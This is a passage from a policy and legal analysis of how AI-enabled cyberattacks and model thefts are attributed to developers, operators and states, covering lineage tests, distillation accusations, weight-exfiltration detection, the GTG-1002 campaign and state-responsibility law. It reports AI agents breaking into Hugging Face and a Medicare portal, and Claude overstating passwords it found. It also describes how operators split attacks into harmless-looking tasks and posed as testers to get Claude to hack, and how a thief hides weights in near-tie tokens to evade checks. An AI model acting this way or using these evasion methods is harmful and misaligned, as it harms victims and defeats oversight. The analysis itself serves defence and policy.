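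Attribution is much harder when investigators have only a log of an agent's text and cannot question the agent. One version of the method looks for phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of the training on reshuffled data and checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. The second version worked with as few as 320 tokens on very small models, but it stopped working after fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the original amount of data, so it is poorly suited to altered models.

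Normally only the developer knows the order of its training data. If the US government suspected that an attacker had used a Chinese model, it would need the Chinese company to run the test or share part of the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing a portion, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. But a developer that wanted to falsely claim a rival's model as its own could sort the articles by the probability the rival's model assigns them and present the result as the training order. Depositing a sealed record of the order before the incident would prevent this.

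### Distillation

A distilled model learns from another model's answers and contains none of its weights. Zhu and colleagues' test therefore treats the two models as independent. This is correct for a test of whether one model's weights derive from another's, but it could mislead an official who takes "independent" to mean that one model was developed without the other.

Investigators must instead look for traces in the student's behaviour. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) says it is quite difficult to tell from a single model whether it was distilled. The researchers had more success comparing a model with an earlier version of itself to see whether it had moved towards a particular teacher. They warn that modern models are already so entangled that the candidate teachers may have learned from each other.

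The teacher's developer may have better evidence in its own records. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) considers an auditor who takes the questions the suspected firm sent to the teacher and tests whether the suspect model shows signs of training on the answers. The auditor can calculate a p-value, but only after someone identifies which accounts belonged to the suspected firm.

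A watermark can also pass from teacher to student. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found a watermark in a model trained on 40,000 texts from a watermarked model. American watermarks could therefore, in principle, have turned up in Chinese models, as Bessent claimed in July. Students trained on unwatermarked text set off the detector slightly more often than the intended 1% of the time, so the paper recommends including such students when setting the threshold. A frontier model also learns from far more text than the student in this experiment, which could dilute the signal. If the public web contains enough watermarked text, a model might also pick up a watermark even though its developer never used the teacher.

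### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of using "obfuscated" distillation to free-ride on its investment, in a memo to the US House Select Committee on China reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). On 23 February, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), saying that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026).

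Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request data and other technical clues, and that industry partners had seen similar activity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* adds that MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The article also notes that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had not explained its claims in detail.

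This evidence concerns who sent the requests. It could be strong, but outsiders cannot check it without records held by Anthropic and its partners. It does not establish whether the answers were used to train a particular Chinese model, or how much difference they made. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are under 1% of the total, so these figures are weaker evidence that distillation shaped its models than they are for MiniMax's.

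In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. They would also make it harder to trace a customer who used an American model in an attack.

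Anthropic also widened its accusations that month, claiming that Chinese labs had sent their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If this is true, an attacker could target a company through what appears to be a Chinese model while an American model on American servers generates the answers. Investigators testing the answers might correctly identify Claude, but the Chinese service's records would list the wrong model.

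The main public reply is still the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's argument that distillation is a neutral technique. Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate and says companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The ministry's argument does not address Anthropic's complaint, which is about fake accounts and access from a country where Anthropic does not offer its services.

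### What a proven ancestor establishes

Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open model. A programmer in a third country trains away its refusals and posts the altered version online. A criminal group downloads it and runs it on a rented server to disable an American water company's billing system. Police seize the server and give the weights to American investigators.

Zhu and colleagues' second test would probably link the weights to the Chinese model with high confidence. Investigators would then know somebody made the attackers' model after the original came out. If they also found an identical copy among the altered versions posted online, they could identify the programmer's account. But the programmer may know nothing about the attack, and thousands of other people could have downloaded the same file. Knowing which model the weights came from would not show who the criminals are,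 where they live or who pays them. Investigators would have to learn that from the server rental, the payments and the ransom demand, as they would if the group had used no AI.

Of the three possible triggers for a duty to notify, only the developer's nationality would require China to report this attack. The objection, as with any open model, is that the Chinese company no longer controls the copy. The United States also does not need China to tell it what the original model can do, because American experts can download and test it.

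This is a good argument against making the publisher's state responsible for stopping the attack, but a weaker one against asking it for a warning. The 1971 agreement treated these as separate duties. The publisher may also know things that are hard to learn from the downloaded model, such as the results of its own safety tests or an unpublished way to make the model misbehave.

Such knowledge can remain useful after somebody alters the model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make a model misbehave, work better on a model's own descendants than on unrelated models. If a publisher knew of a prompt that reliably made its model misbehave, it could share the prompt with a water company facing an agent built on that model, and the company might be able to use it to disrupt the agent.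 The prompt would first need testing on the altered copy, and it would have to stay confidential because the attackers could train the weakness away. The same paper cites a method for detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret phrase triggers. The method needs the original model's weights, so just knowing exactly which version the attackers' model came from would help.

A notice about a dangerous capability in the published version would be most useful before any attack. After an attack, Beijing might have nothing to report until Washington asked. The 1971 agreement let either side request information. For altered open models, a duty to answer such requests may be more useful than a duty to notify. Washington could send the suspect weights, or a sample of the agent's answers, and ask whether the Chinese company recognised them.

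## Stolen copies and unknown operators

Attackers may also use a stolen copy of a model that its developer never published. The theft leaves the original weights in place, so the developer has to notice the copying before a government can warn anyone.

### How a developer could notice

Servers that store weights can record who opened which files and when. These records are most useful against an outsider with a stolen password, who may log in at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar machine, and much less useful against an engineer who copies weights as part of the job, because the theft may look like ordinary work. An intruder with full control of a server may also delete its records, unless the developer keeps copies elsewhere.

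Outbound traffic is another clue to theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) notes that stealing model weights requires sending far more data out of a data centre than stealing customer records does. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it out in under three hours. If the developer limited the server to one megabyte a second, the theft would take more than 11 days, which would give staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits on outbound traffic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. Those rules did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company.

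A server that answers customers has to send out data, and a thief can hide model weights in it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) examines this method. A model often has several plausible choices for the next token, so a hijacked server can choose among them in a pattern that encodes the weights. The thief poses as a customer, collects the answers and decodes them. At one bit per token, a terabyte of weights would take eight trillion tokens, or 80 days of output from a hypothetical service producing 100 billion tokens a day.

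To detect this, the developer can rerun the same prompts on a trusted machine and check that the answers match. Even machines that haven't been tampered with occasionally give different answers because of tiny rounding differences, so a careful thief avoids detection by altering a token only where two choices are almost tied. If one token in 100 is suitable, evading the check this way lengthens the theft from 80 days to about 22 years.

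A patient thief might still steal part of a model, or find a faster service. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine weak evidence from many answers to make stealing slowly less effective. Their running score can start at 1 and change with each answer that the developer reruns.

Suppose 10% of an honest server's answers fail to match, and the developer wants to detect a thief who raises this to 15%. A mismatch multiplies the score by 15/10, or 1.5, and a match multiplies it by 85/90, or about 0.94. On an honest server these factors average 1, so the chance that the score reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the developer monitors it. On the hijacked server, the score would reach 100 after roughly 380 answers.

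Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four models, including against a thief who altered only near-ties. Their limit on false alarms holds only if the mismatch rate measured on trusted traffic also applies to the servers in use. The method checks only answers, so it would miss an employee who carried the file out on a drive.

Sometimes a developer learns of a leak when the model turns up in public. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted Miqu-70B online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's older models. The customer already had the weights, so Mistral's own access records might not have shown anything wrong. If the thief never publishes the file, investigators may have only the model's answers, which the developer could check for a planted fingerprint. A match would show that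 a copy exists, but not who took it or when.

### What developers and governments say about theft

In a 2024 study for RAND, an American research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights. That count comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The researchers considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states and defined five levels of security.

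The study is now more useful as a scale for rating security than as a description of any company's protection. In a later report on protecting developers' research insights, RAND researchers wrote that most leading developers might already be taking the kinds of measures found at the lower levels. A government worried about theft by a rival state would need to know whether developers also meet the upper levels.

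Developers have also disclosed failed attempts to reach their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. The attacker stole API keys, passwords that let software use a paid AI service, from one company. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the unreleased model failed and its own systems were secure throughout. Even a successful attempt might have given the attacker only access that Anthropic could have cancelled, not a copy of the weights.

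American officials use "steal" more broadly. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, primarily in China, of using distillation campaigns "to steal American AI", according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*. Distillation copies no weights, so a government that counted it as theft would be reporting a different kind of event and would be much less certain what the other side now has.

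On 30 April, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) announced that the senator had written to nine AI companies to ask whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies to notify the US government of security threats. The second question suggests that the senator could not assume such policies existed.

### A theft and an attack are separate events

The theft of a model and an attack using the copy could both be reportable incidents, and they may be discovered in either order. The developer might discover the theft a year before anyone uses the copy, or only when a victim's records contain answers that match those of one of its private models. A treaty that treated the two as one incident would leave it unclear when the duty to notify began, and a government that had reported the theft might think it had no duty to report the attack.

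The developer's government may know only of the theft, and the victim's government only of the attack. If a state stole the model, that state may be the only one that knows of both. It would learn nothing new about the theft from a notice from the developer's government, but the notice would confirm that its copy is genuine. The developer's government therefore has another reason to stay silent, besides embarrassment and the risk of revealing how the developer detected the theft.

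The developer's government often won't know whether the thief works for the rival state. If criminals took the model and are operating from China, the Chinese police may be the only people who can arrest them. Beijing would also have reason to protect its own networks from the copy. If Washington said nothing and the copy later attacked a Chinese power company, investigators might recognise an American model and suspect the US government. An earlier notice would count against that suspicion, although a distrustful government could see it as an alibi prepared in advance.

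A company's judgement about who was responsible for a breach can also determine whether it tells its own government. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an employee forum, but did not get into the systems where the company builds its models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that executives had told staff and the board but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

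### Evidence about the operator

Whether an attacker uses a stolen, open or rented model, investigators still have to find out who is running it. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume the companies involved cooperate.

| Evidence | What it can show, and how soon | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | Within hours, the name, email address and requests linked to an account | The name may be false, or the attacker may have stolen the account |
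| Network addresses | Within hours, the last computer that passed on the traffic | That computer may be a relay in another country |
| Rented computers | Within days, the files, logins and other targets on a server | The attacker may have wiped the server or rented it through somebody else |
| Payments | Within days or weeks, the card or bank account used | The card may be stolen |
| Tools and code | Within days, similarities to earlier attacks | Many attackers use the same public tools, and some copy each other's code |
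| Timing | After weeks of activity, likely working hours and holidays | Countries share time zones, and agents can work all night |
| Intelligence sources | Within hours if an agency is already watching the group; otherwise months, or never | Other governments usually can't check the source |

Intelligence can be much faster and more direct than forensic work. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had penetrated the network of the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear in 2014 and could watch its members through a security camera. The Dutch warned the United States while the group was attacking the State Department. Without such access, an agency may have to wait for an operator to make a mistake.

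A stolen API key makes account records misleading, because the requests appear to come from the key's owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political groups entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with the owners' normal traffic. Relays can also obscure who sent a request. Anthropic investigated one account that belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so identifying the account holder would not have identified who wrote a particular request.

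Skill used to be a useful clue to who was behind an operation, since only some groups could run a large and complex one. Anthropic now considers it unreliable, because AI lets individuals do work that once needed a team. Public attack software also makes skill a weaker clue, as anyone can download it.

Developers of rented models have the operator's own requests as evidence, which older investigations lacked. In a group it calls GTG-10007, Anthropic identified two operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group scouted foreign government networks and collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, but Anthropic says the group's hands-on intrusions concentrated on victims inside China. Even with the operators' university and job prospects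 known, it is uncertain whether they worked for the state, a future employer or themselves.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of a foreign operator using an American model dates from mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group the company named GTG-1002 had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases.

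The operators chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Claude then searched networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people approved steps such as moving from scouting to an attack. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

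Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It publicly disclosed the campaign on 13 November, about two months after discovering it, and said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full report gives no evidence for that conclusion.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the evidence in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not disclose other evidence.

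The overlap with earlier groups is probably the strongest of these clues, but outsiders need the server addresses and code to judge it. The choice of targets is weaker evidence, because many intelligence services want access to large technology companies and governments. Office hours are weaker still, since several other places share China's time zone and operators elsewhere could work the same hours. The holiday pause is more distinctive, though a single pause could be a coincidence.

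Much of the criticism concerned missing technical detail. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as malicious addresses or files that let defenders look for the same attacker. Toby Murray made a similar complaint in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said defenders had not even received an "attribution hint". Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs. That may have helped them protect their systems, but it did not let the public or the Chinese government check the accusation.

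Other critics asked how much the AI had done. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that it was unclear which tasks the attackers could have done with standard tools. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its online summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. The true peak was thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". This mistake affects the account of the attack's speed more than the evidence about who ran it.

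Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a Chinese state group would more likely have built its own system than used an American service whose staff could detect it. She explained the choice by saying that the hackers wanted attention. The later GTG-10007 case suggests a simpler possibility, that Chinese-speaking operators use Claude because it works well and accept the risk of losing their accounts.

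Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, responded on 14 November that he was not familiar with the report, criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The ministry responded similarly to the American advisory on distillation in September 2026, when its spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "unfounded accusations or smears", according to AP. A general denial doesn't help resolve the case, but Anthropic had published little that China could have answered in detail.

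Some of Anthropic's findings were more certain than others. It knew which model the attackers had used because the requests were in its own records. It could see their instructions to Claude, but not what they did without Claude. The claim about the Chinese state depended partly on evidence that only Anthropic and its partners held.

A duty to notify based on the operator's location would have required China to report what Anthropic believes was China's own espionage, which no government is likely to do. A duty based on the developer's nationality would have required the United States to warn China, the suspected state, possibly while Anthropic was still looking for the group's accounts.

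### Forged traces

An attacker can also plant evidence against another country. On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It knocked out the official website and wireless internet, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Security researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer. Some soon found similarities to the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, while others found fragments of code linked to Chinese groups.

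One of the strongest links to North Korea was a hidden record in Olympic Destroyer known as the Rich header. Microsoft's programming tools add this record to the programs they build, listing which versions of the tools the programmer used. Olympic Destroyer's record exactly matched one from earlier Lazarus software. But Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the rest of the program was built with a newer version of the tools than the one listed. The attackers had apparently copied the record from the North Korean program to implicate Lazarus.

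Kaspersky published this in March 2018, after American officials had told The Washington Post on 24 February that Russian military intelligence was responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean. The public accusation came only in October 2020, when the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, and Britain said the Russians had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

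If a duty to notify had required a named culprit, a government relying on the first technical findings might have blamed North Korea or China, and one waiting for public proof might have said nothing for more than two and a half years. A notice in February 2018 could instead have described the damage and listed the conflicting clues, with a warning that some might be false.

AI agents may now make forgery easier. Anthropic describes agents that rewrite a Russian-linked group's malware whenever security products detect it. An operator could ask a similar agent to imitate another group's code. Investigators can reduce the risk by giving more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as long-term control of the same servers or payments traceable to a real person.

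### Agent identifiers and customer checks

Labeling AI agents in advance can make their operators easier to identify. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers that let others look up information about an AI system. A website could use one to find out which model an agent runs on, who is responsible for it and whom to contact when it misbehaves. If the developer signs the identifier cryptographically, a stranger can't pass as a well-known company just by copying its name.

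Identifiers would be most useful when an honest operator's agent goes wrong. If the agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal had carried one, and the portal had recorded it, officials could have traced the agent to OpenAI, but only after discovering the breach. An identifier can also get lost when an agent escapes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found their own way onto the internet, so a label that OpenAI added at its official connection might have been missing from their traffic.

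Criminals have no reason to label their agents, and they may use stolen credentials that identify somebody else. A website could block agents without identifiers, but only if it recognised them as agents, and some agents control an ordinary web browser as a person would.

Customer checks happen earlier, when somebody opens an account or rents computers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should verify their customers' identities, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers. Anthropic now asks some users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail.

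Determined operators get around these checks. According to Anthropic, GTG-50020 used automated tools to pass identity checks on other online services. It also sent victims to fake verification pages that forwarded their details to the actual service, so a real person completed the check and the attacker took over the session. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts.

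Stricter checks would catch more of this, but they would also inconvenience legitimate customers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. She said their efforts to detect and prevent misuse have had "mixed success".

A developer's customer checks do nothing once an operator has its own copy of the weights. If the operator rents computers, the rental company may be the only business with records of it. That company can keep names, payments and login addresses for investigators without monitoring what customers run. Checks by rental companies are most useful for the largest models, which need expensive equipment that few criminals own. Operators can avoid these checks by running small models on a single personal computer or on hacked machines, or by renting from a company in a country that doesn't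 require them.

A state that steals a model can run it in its own data centres, where no outside company would check its identity or keep records for foreign investigators. Another government might then have to rely on intelligence sources to identify the operator.

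## When a state answers for a private model

Once investigators know who was running a model, they can ask whether a state is legally responsible for what that operator did. The main guide is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of the rules discussed here as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution in this legal sense means treating someone's conduct as the state's own.

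International law generally holds states responsible only for the conduct of government bodies and of people acting on their behalf, not for everything their citizens and companies do. An attack with a Chinese model is therefore not an act of China just because a Chinese company trained the model. The International Law Commission quotes the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which required "reasonable certainty" about who the actors were and how they were associated with the state. Investigators who have identified the model but not the operator cannot meet that standard.

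### Links between an operator and a state

Article 4 covers state organs, which include ministries, armies, police forces, courts and local councils. If France is right that a unit of the Revolutionary Guards carried out the refrigerator attacks, the attacks were acts of Iran, and France does not have to show that a minister ordered them. Under Article 7, an organ's official conduct counts as the state's even when the organ disobeys instructions. In a case from the 1920s, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means that came with it.

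Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the law empowers to exercise public authority. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state answers for the company's policing but not for its ticket sales. If a law authorised an AI company to find and disable criminals' servers, Article 5 would cover that work but not the company's ordinary chatbot business.

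Article 8 covers the conduct of private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. The International Court of Justice held that this turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

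### Effective control and overall control

The hardest question under Article 8 is how much control makes a state responsible for a private actor's conduct. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, rebels it had funded and supplied in their war against the Nicaraguan government, but not for everything the contras did. To make the United States responsible for their abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened.

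The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in 1999, in its case against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. To decide whether the war in Bosnia counted as international, it asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. This meant helping to plan and supervise their military operations as well as financing and equipping them, but it didn't require directing each operation.

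The International Law Commission noted that the Yugoslavia tribunal, which applied the looser "overall control" test in Tadić, was judging an individual's criminal guilt, not a state's responsibility. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice kept the effective control test and objected that overall control would stretch state responsibility too far. A government that relies on overall control to accuse another state should therefore expect that state to reject the test.

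### Three laboratories

The conduct of a private laboratory such as OpenAI is unlikely to meet either test. There is no public evidence that American officials chose the targets or supervised the model tests that led agents into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. Regulating a company or receiving its briefings does not amount to control. Australia could pursue the company instead, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that the rules on liability and compensation for cross-border AI harm are still underdeveloped. The Tech Policy Press opinion article *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* favours criminal penalties as well as damages, partly because a court could then order a company to withdraw a model.

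Attribution is harder to decide when a state funds the laboratory. Suppose a Chinese province owns most of a laboratory and pays for its computers, and one of the laboratory's AI agents breaks into an American hospital. The Commission treats state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they exercise public authority or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. When a state-owned oil company in Iran seized property, the claims tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct it.

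Funding alone would not satisfy the overall control test either. If provincial officials also helped plan and supervise the laboratory's hacking, their involvement might satisfy that test without proof that they knew about the hospital. The effective control test would require evidence that they directed the operation that reached the hospital. The overall control test was designed for organised armed groups, and it is doubtful that it suits a company. Government awareness alone, which American agencies alleged in the distillation dispute, would satisfy neither test.

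The third case is a contractor working for an army. If the army tells the contractor to break into a foreign ministry with an AI agent, the break-in is the state's act under Article 8. But suppose the army asks the contractor to test the army's own network, and the agent breaks into a foreign bank's network. The International Law Commission says that a state giving lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally assume the risk that they will carry out the instructions unlawfully. The test is whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it, and breaking into a bank probably went beyond it.

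The answer could change if soldiers were directing the operation as it happened, because a state with effective control is responsible for the conduct even when someone ignores a particular instruction. It could also change if national law gave the contractor part of the army's public authority. Articles 5 and 7 would then make the state responsible even if the contractor had exceeded its instructions. *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* also discusses a state's responsibility for failing to ensure that a system it is developing or buying complies with international law.

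Some lawyers doubt that these rules suit highly autonomous systems. Jaemin Lee thinks state responsibility for AI depends on first settling what kind of thing an AI is, but a reply published by Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the existing rules are sufficient. That seems right for an army's own AI agents. Mexico had to answer for the officers who shot Caire even though they made their own decisions, and a state can hardly have a weaker link to software that its own soldiers started.

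### Responsibility for silence

A state that is not responsible for an attack can still be responsible for failing to warn about it. If officials know of a danger and say nothing, their silence is the conduct of a state organ, whoever was running the model. That silence is wrongful only if the state had a legal obligation to warn. The September 2026 announcements of the incident channel contain no such obligation, so any claim would have to rely on general international law.

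This matters most for accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. When a private laboratory's AI agent causes an accident, a state will seldom be responsible for the act itself, but it may have known enough to warn others.

### The Corfu Channel judgment

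The leading authority on this duty is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). On 22 October 1946, four British warships were sailing through a channel between Corfu and the Albanian coast that the British navy had earlier cleared of mines. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine off the Bay of Saranda, and the *Volage* hit another while towing it. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the channel, all recently laid in Albanian waters.

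Britain had three theories. It maintained that Albania had laid the mines but offered no evidence, and Albania said it had no navy. Britain then argued mainly that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's agreement. A former Yugoslav naval officer, Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships that left port around 18 October. The Court found this insufficient for a charge of "exceptional gravity". The alliance between Albania and Yugoslavia did not prove that they had acted together, and nobody had established that Yugoslavia owned mines of that type. The Court concluded that the minelayers remained unknown.

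Britain's last argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The Court held that a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knows everything that happens there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But the victim of a wrong committed on another state's territory often cannot collect direct evidence, so the Court let Britain rely more freely on inferences, provided they left no reasonable doubt. A journal note, *Corfu Channel Case*, calls this approach subtler than a presumption that would have required Albania to prove it had not been negligent.

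The first group of facts concerned Albania's behaviour. It watched the channel closely, with lookouts under orders to report every movement, and had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946. When British minesweepers cleared the channel in November, Albania protested against their presence but not against the minelaying in its waters. It also did not open an inquiry, although Greece did.

The court's experts estimated that laying the mines took two to two and a half hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. In a test on a moonless night in January 1949, observers at one of the lookout posts saw a small ship sailing without lights and heard its engine from 1,800 metres away. The experts concluded that coastguards keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying.

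The Court therefore found that Albania had known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships. It derived this duty from "elementary considerations of humanity", from the freedom of ships to travel by sea, and from the rule that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. If someone had laid the mines only the night before, Albania might not have had time to warn all shipping, but it could still have warned the British squadron, which a lookout reported at about 13:00, almost two hours before the first explosion. Albania was responsible for the deaths and damage because it had done nothing.

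In his *Dissenting opinion*, Judge Krylov doubted that indirect evidence could establish a state's responsibility and noted that nobody had discovered who laid the mines. But the Court found Albania responsible for its own failure to warn, which did not depend on the minelayers' identity. His objection would be stronger if the Court had held Albania responsible for laying the mines.

### What a government knows about a model

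Suppose an agent running on servers in Virginia attacks a Chinese hospital, and China argues that Washington must have known. The lookouts at Corfu worked for Albania, so what they saw counted as the state's knowledge. In Virginia, the people best placed to notice the attack would work for a cloud company or a developer, and because they are private individuals, their knowledge would not automatically count as the government's. China also could not assume that the company had told officials, since Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the new US state reporting laws covered the Hugging Face attack.

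The visibility test would also be harder to repeat. A court could ask experts whether a normal watch over the data centre would have revealed the attack, but an agent breaking into a hospital may send encrypted traffic similar to that of thousands of legitimate customers. Governments also do not normally watch every rented server the way Albania watched its coast. A court could more easily infer that the state knew about the attack if the agent were running in a military data centre, or if an intelligence agency had been monitoring the operator.

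Reporting laws affect the inference too. China requires many network operators to report serious incidents within hours, so a court could more easily infer that the government knew of an intrusion into a Chinese power company. A government with no such law could more convincingly claim ignorance, which gives it a reason not to adopt one.

The part of the judgment about Albania's later behaviour applies much better here. If China gives Washington the server's address and asks it to stop the attack, Washington knows from that moment that an attack is alleged. The Court also said that a state cannot answer a request for an explanation just by claiming ignorance, and may have to say what it did to find out what happened. A message over the incident channel could therefore be important evidence of when the receiving government learned of the danger, even if it never replied.

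The judgment applies less well once the harm is over. Albania could have stopped the British ships before they reached the mines, whereas OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its models a week after the attack ended. A later notice might help the victim repair its systems but would not have prevented the original harm. The duty to warn would be more useful for an agent that was still active or a stolen model that someone was preparing to use.

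If a criminal in Brazil downloads an open-weight Chinese model and runs it there, the attack does not involve China's territory. Beijing might still know that the model could endanger lives, and "elementary considerations of humanity" could support a duty to warn. But the mines at Corfu lay in Albania's own waters, so applying that principle to a model running abroad would go well beyond what the Court decided.

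### Due diligence in cyberspace

Due diligence is a state's duty not to knowingly tolerate harmful activity on its territory. It requires reasonable steps against the attacks a state knows about, not the prevention of every attack. States disagree over whether it binds them in cyberspace. The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015), whose 20 members included Americans and Chinese, recommended that states not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. Its report says that states "must not" use proxies for such acts, but only that they "should seek" to stop private attackers on their territory from committing them.

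France, Germany and the Netherlands regard due diligence as a legal obligation that also applies online. The United States, Britain and Israel have argued that there is too little state practice to establish a binding rule online. Their position leaves the Corfu judgment intact but limits how far others can extend it. China has said in a paper on sovereignty in cyberspace that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used against other states' security. Beijing could therefore accept a legal duty of this kind more easily than Washington, though it might not do so in a case about its own hackers.

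The strongest argument for a binding duty is that attackers can hide behind any government that ignores them. Opponents worry that it would push governments to monitor private networks, or that poor countries would be blamed for attacks they could not detect. A duty that began only when a state received a specific warning would avoid most of these problems, but it would miss incidents that only a company or its government knew about, as with the Medicare breach until September.

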